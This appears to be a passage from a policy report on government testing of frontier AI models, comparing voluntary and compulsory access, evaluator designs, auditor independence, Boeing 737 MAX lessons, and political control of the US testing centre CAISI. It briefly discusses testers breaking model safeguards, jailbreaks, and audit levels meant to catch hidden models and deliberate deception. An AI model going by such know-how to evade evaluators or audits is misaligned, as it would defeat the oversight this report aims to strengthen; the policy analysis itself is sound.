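These state laws also may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 that would temporarily override some of them. If Congress overrode them without creating national duties in their place, the federal government would have only agreements that companies can abandon.

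### The case for compulsion

The most obvious argument for a legal duty is that a government sometimes needs to test a model whose developer does not want it to. For example, the EU waited months for Mythos, and Britain was reportedly excluded from Mythos 5.1. Neither case proves that the developer had anything to hide. But a company that knew about an embarrassing flaw would have the strongest reason to refuse, so voluntary testing may miss the models that most need it.

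A duty would also be fairer to companies that already cooperate. Suppose two competitors are ready to release similar models, and one spends three weeks letting a government test its model first. The other gains three weeks of sales and publicity. If both had to wait, neither would lose its place in the market by cooperating. Anthropic has called for rules of this kind to become regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

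Testers with legal powers could also publish a harsh report without risking their access to the next model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos.

### What compulsion could cost

A law can make a company hand over its source code, but it cannot easily make an engineer disclose that a flaw was never really fixed. Every major success that governments have published in finding flaws in a leading closed system came from a voluntary partnership.

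Fines could make engineers less candid. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading information as well as for breaking the Act's safety rules, so a careful lawyer would want to check every answer and might advise engineers to volunteer nothing. As a result, the testers could receive more documents but know less about where to look for flaws.

Formal procedures are also slow. The AI Office has to consult the board, justify its request and set a deadline, and the company may dispute the choice of experts. New versions of leading models arrive about every ten weeks, so a company could replace a model before the office finishes evaluating it. A developer that dislikes the rules can also delay its model's release in Europe, or limit the model to selected partners elsewhere.

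These objections are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for them, because nobody has yet published the results of a compulsory test of a leading closed model. The successes of voluntary testing also come from companies that chose to cooperate, so they are not evidence of how well it works with companies that don't. The EU's AI Office can still begin with a dialogue and use its Article 92 powers only if the company stops cooperating, which gives the company a reason to help from the start.

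Aviation offers one way to keep developers candid when the law imposes duties on them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A law on AI testing could require access to the model and similarly protect companies from fines over flaws they disclose promptly and repair. The protection would need limits, or a company could carelessly release a flawed product and escape punishment by reporting the flaws the next day.

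## How should a public evaluator be built?

A law that gives officials access to a model achieves little if there are too few of them to test it, if they lack the experience to find flaws, or if they are too close to the company to report them. Governments have organised this testing in several ways, and more money would not fix all of the weaknesses.

### Five designs

| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence | Publication | Power to act |
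|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute (UK AISI) | By agreement, sometimes deep | Strong on AI and on breaking safeguards | Needs developers' goodwill and answers to ministers | Frequent but selective | None |
| Centre in a standards agency (CAISI) | By agreement | Skilled but small, with help from other agencies | Needs developers' goodwill, and the White House can redirect it | Methods and Chinese models, little on American ones | None |
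| Security agency (the NSA) | By agreement, up to 30 days early | Hacking and secret intelligence | May want to exploit the flaws it finds | Almost none | Decides which models count as "covered" |
| Regulator (the EU AI Office) | Can demand the model | Still hiring | Does not need goodwill, but belongs to the European Commission | No test results so far | The Commission can order changes and impose fines |
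| Private auditors under public rules | By contract or by law | Varied, and easy to expand | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Often needs the client's consent | Can refuse to approve a company's claims |

UK AISI and CAISI have the best published records of finding flaws, and neither can force a developer to do anything. This is weak evidence against regulators, because the EU AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026. But their records suggest a skilled team can be useful years before a government passes a law.

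Most of these bodies belong to organisations that want something else from AI companies. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tries to attract AI investment. CAISI is supposed to be industry's main contact in the US government, and NIST expects it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Their testers can still do honest work, but their superiors may have reasons to soften an embarrassing result. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem, because it both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

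A security agency has more expertise in hacking but may not have enough to spare. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from a legal think tank, points out that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and purged the NSA's leadership before giving both agencies a role in testing AI. The Treasury, which shares that role, knows about threats to banks but has little experience with AI.

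### Which tests need a public body?

Governments do not have to run every test themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of safety checks and audits, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A different body can do each one. For radio equipment in the United States, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the firms.

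Their method for assigning these jobs has three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the work involves sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or a government-appointed auditor. The company may choose its auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

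The next step is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits and they involve little sensitive information, private firms have an advantage because they can expand faster than a government department. The last step is to match the job to the type of auditor, taking incentives into account. An auditor chosen by the company may be lenient in the hope of being rehired, while one appointed by the government has a reason to impress the government.

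Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing advanced AI for critical risks, especially when the tests need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could audit how a company is run, do most of its computer security checks, and run standard black-box tests, all under public supervision.

### Applying the method to cyberattacks

Suppose a government wants to know how much a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. This audit is critical on all four counts. Most victims would be outsiders, and the risk is hard to predict because models are getting better at hacking so quickly. Verification takes a lot of work, and UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. The work is also sensitive, since testers need a version of the model without its hacking safeguards and may end up with working attacks.

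Five developers make perhaps 26 major releases a year, which is a manageable number to audit. UK AISI, the intelligence agencies and private firms such as Irregular have the necessary skills. A public body should therefore lead the testing and judge the results, with help from private specialists. UK AISI worked in much this way on Zero Energy, which SpecterOps helped build. By contrast, a private firm could run a published set of hacking puzzles automatically, with ordinary access, and report a score.

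This method is less useful for deciding how many teams should look for flaws. It identifies a suitable auditor, but even an excellent team will miss flaws that people who work differently would notice. To test safeguards, a government might want its own team and a private team to attack the same system separately.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff. They scaled the number of people who do similar work in other industries to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. This gave 600–900 people based on aviation, 100–200 based on medical devices, and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate multiplies an actual team of about 40 people by more than 30. The researchers call their figures rough.

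A direct calculation gives a similar answer. A single threat is expected to need up to a dozen auditors. If a dozen people work on each of four threats for two months per model, evaluating 26 models a year would take about 208 full-time staff, roughly twice UK AISI's technical staff. Using one team of five per model would take only about 22 people, but each team could not cover every threat.

The study describes how industries divide up the work but does not measure which arrangement is safest. It lists aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs. Yet American officials had delegated much of the checking of one aircraft to its manufacturer.

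### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. This saves money and uses the knowledge of the engineers who designed the aircraft. By the time of the 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

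Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

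These employees owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them. In an internal survey, 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers who wanted to stay on schedule often overruled technical experts. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

The FAA had the legal power to demand the simulator results but did not know that it needed to ask. The EU AI Office could obtain thousands of documents from a developer and still miss the one transcript that matters. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for raw test results, including failures, and by repeating a random sample of the company's tests. It also needs a way for engineers to contact it without going through their managers. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR, which lets employees share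 confidential information, is an early version of this.

Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can work. Aircraft manufacturers do much of the routine checking, and commercial flying in rich countries is still exceptionally safe. But aviation officials can compare a new part with published standards and decades of experience. AI evaluators have far less to compare a new model with, so a developer's mistaken assumption is harder to spot.

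### How much assurance can a private auditor give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent private experts use confidential information to check developers' claims and practices. They think governments may struggle to hire enough specialists, but they also doubt that the public should trust companies to evaluate themselves.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still miss the main danger. The prototype behind most of the activity in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered it. A product's settings can also change after the audit, and components that are safe alone can be dangerous together, as happened with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

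The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what a tester can see.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some confidential documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between company documents and real practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
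| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access, decision records, samples of training data, staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Hidden models and long-running deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

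The first two levels differ greatly in practice. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence of a certain ability. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

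The researchers estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 audits of 26 models a year would cost about $8 million to $16 million. That could exceed CAISI's whole budget, but it would be a minor expense for the companies. The harder problem is keeping the results current. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Automated checks could detect when a company had replaced the model, but people would still have to decide whether the change mattered.

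### Auditors who need their clients

A company that pays its auditor can influence the result without asking for anything improper. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest but damaging audit would have put both payments at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

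Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and accept waiting periods before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for lenient terms. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

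Some of these rules are difficult to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its income. An audit firm whose only clients were five equally large developers would get 20% from each. To stay below 15%, it would need at least seven such clients or some work outside advanced AI. Many of the best experts also own shares in a developer they used to work for. The proposal would let them work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead the audit.

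Changing who pays the auditors may be more effective than adding rules. Insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, could hire the auditors, or a regulator could pay them from a fee charged to every developer. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence about them. In an encouraging experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The effect on AI audits might be smaller, because a half-hearted attempt to break a safeguard is harder to catch than a false pollution reading.

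The White House Accord lets companies choose their auditors. A government could keep most of that arrangement but appoint the auditors from an approved list, so they would no longer need to please the companies they audit.

### Political control of CAISI

Public funding does not make an evaluator independent of politicians. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was reportedly out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

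His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. CAISI had three heads in about four months, just as it was starting work under its new agreements with developers.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI could continue testing privately. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials.

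Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted it to work alongside CAISI, and he asked the White House to allow publication where possible. His objection is probably not partisan, since he belongs to the president's party and shares its aim of staying ahead of China.

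NIST lists several CAISI publications since then, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and a guide to preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. In November, NIST invited comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The guide could be useful for tests like Anthropic's biology trial, which had no comparison group.

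The list's last report devoted to an American company's new model dates from 2024, so these reports stopped well before the June order. The order mainly removed the chance that CAISI would start publishing them again after five American companies had agreed to give it access.

White House control has since become more direct. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

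Companies can also use political contacts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, but a cabinet secretary probably would not have listened to a university team with the same finding. A company with less serious evidence might have been able to harm a competitor the same way.

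Congress could give an evaluator more protection. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines. Its members serve fixed terms, it publishes its findings, and the Transportation Department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. A similar AI board could embarrass a developer or a government department without the power to punish either. Fixed terms offer limited protection, since Trump dismissed one of the safety board's members in 2025. A legal duty to publish would probably be harder to evade quietly than a rule about who can dismiss the director.

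### The argument for secrecy

The officials who restricted CAISI's reports were reportedly worried that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Criminals could learn from a public report which model is most useful to them, and details of a failed safeguard could help them attack it. Developers could also train their models on published test questions. If an intelligence agency wrote the test, the questions might also reveal what the agency knows about a foreign government's computers.

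These are good reasons to withhold prompts, test questions and details of unrepaired flaws, but weaker reasons to withhold everything else. UK AISI has published how long its experts took to break safeguards, while withholding the jailbreaks and sometimes the product's name. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the secret tests with medicine approval and vehicle safety regulation. Agencies in those fields also handle trade secrets, but they publish criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can later examine.

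Secrecy also makes the evaluator's own mistakes harder to find. UK AISI disclosed that a faulty router had made the Zero Energy test easier than intended, so readers could allow for it. If a classified test had the same fault, officials might wrongly label a model dangerous, and neither the developer nor an outside expert could find out why.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the government's testing framework under freedom of information law and then sued. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus thinks they revealed very little of the framework. A public evaluator would do better to publish its criteria and the number of models tested from the start, then publish results once developers have repaired the flaws or a fixed period has passed. Officials could extend the period for flaws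 that nobody can repair, such as those in open-weight models.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified tests, and its director decides whether a model meets the definition of a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no qualified outsider can catch an error. If the agency set the threshold badly, it would apply that threshold itself and find nothing wrong. The order also has no published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early, so a rejected company cannot tell whether officials treated it fairly.

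The Federation proposes adding an independent assessor from the federally funded research and development centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as institutions that contractors run and the government supports, usually through a long relationship with one agency. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on developers for income. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

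Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

This would help considerably in catching technical mistakes. It would do less about political pressure or the NSA's interest in exploiting flaws, because the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays several of them. An assessor that depends on the department might hesitate to contradict one of its agencies. Requiring the NSA to explain any disagreement in writing to the congressional intelligence committees would help, even if the explanation stayed secret.

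The European Commission also combines roles, since it both investigates and fines companies. But a company can see the Commission's preliminary findings, reply to them and challenge a fine in court. Such appeals are another way to correct mistakes when one body makes most of the decisions.

### Capture

An evaluator can also come to see things as the companies it tests do, even without bribery. Political scientists call this regulatory capture. People who know how to attack advanced models have often worked at the companies that build them. For example, Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Excluding everyone with that background, as the White House apparently excluded Burns, would leave governments with far fewer experts.

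A tester's next job may create a bigger conflict of interest than their last one. Someone who hopes to earn several times as much at a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. Governments could require testers to wait before joining a developer and pay them during the wait. If ten UK AISI staff on the top salary of £145,000 left for developers each year, paying each of them for a six-month wait would cost about £725,000 a year. But the rule might put off recruits who see the institute as a short break from industry.

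A tester who owns shares in Anthropic should not test its models, or OpenAI's either, because a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of those shares. A public register of staff members' past employers and investments would let outsiders check that they had sold such shares, as UK AISI's chair did, or had at least avoided tests in which they had an interest.

Even a tester with no personal ties to a developer may need its goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers' fear of bad publicity can also lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. An institute could protect itself by agreeing with the developer, before a test begins, on what it may publish. It could also regularly list the models it has asked to test and those it has received. With such a list, Britain would not have had to rely on a newspaper to learn that Anthropic had reportedly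 withheld Mythos 5.1.

A government could also create a separate regulator that would demand access to the model only if the developer stopped cooperating. The institute's access would no longer depend entirely on goodwill, but its testers would not be the people who impose fines. The institute would have to promise not to pass on everything the developer's engineers told it, so that they would keep talking openly. It would still need to warn the regulator about an immediate danger, but the law would have to define that exception narrowly. Otherwise, companies' lawyers would treat every conversation with the institute as a conversation with the regulator.
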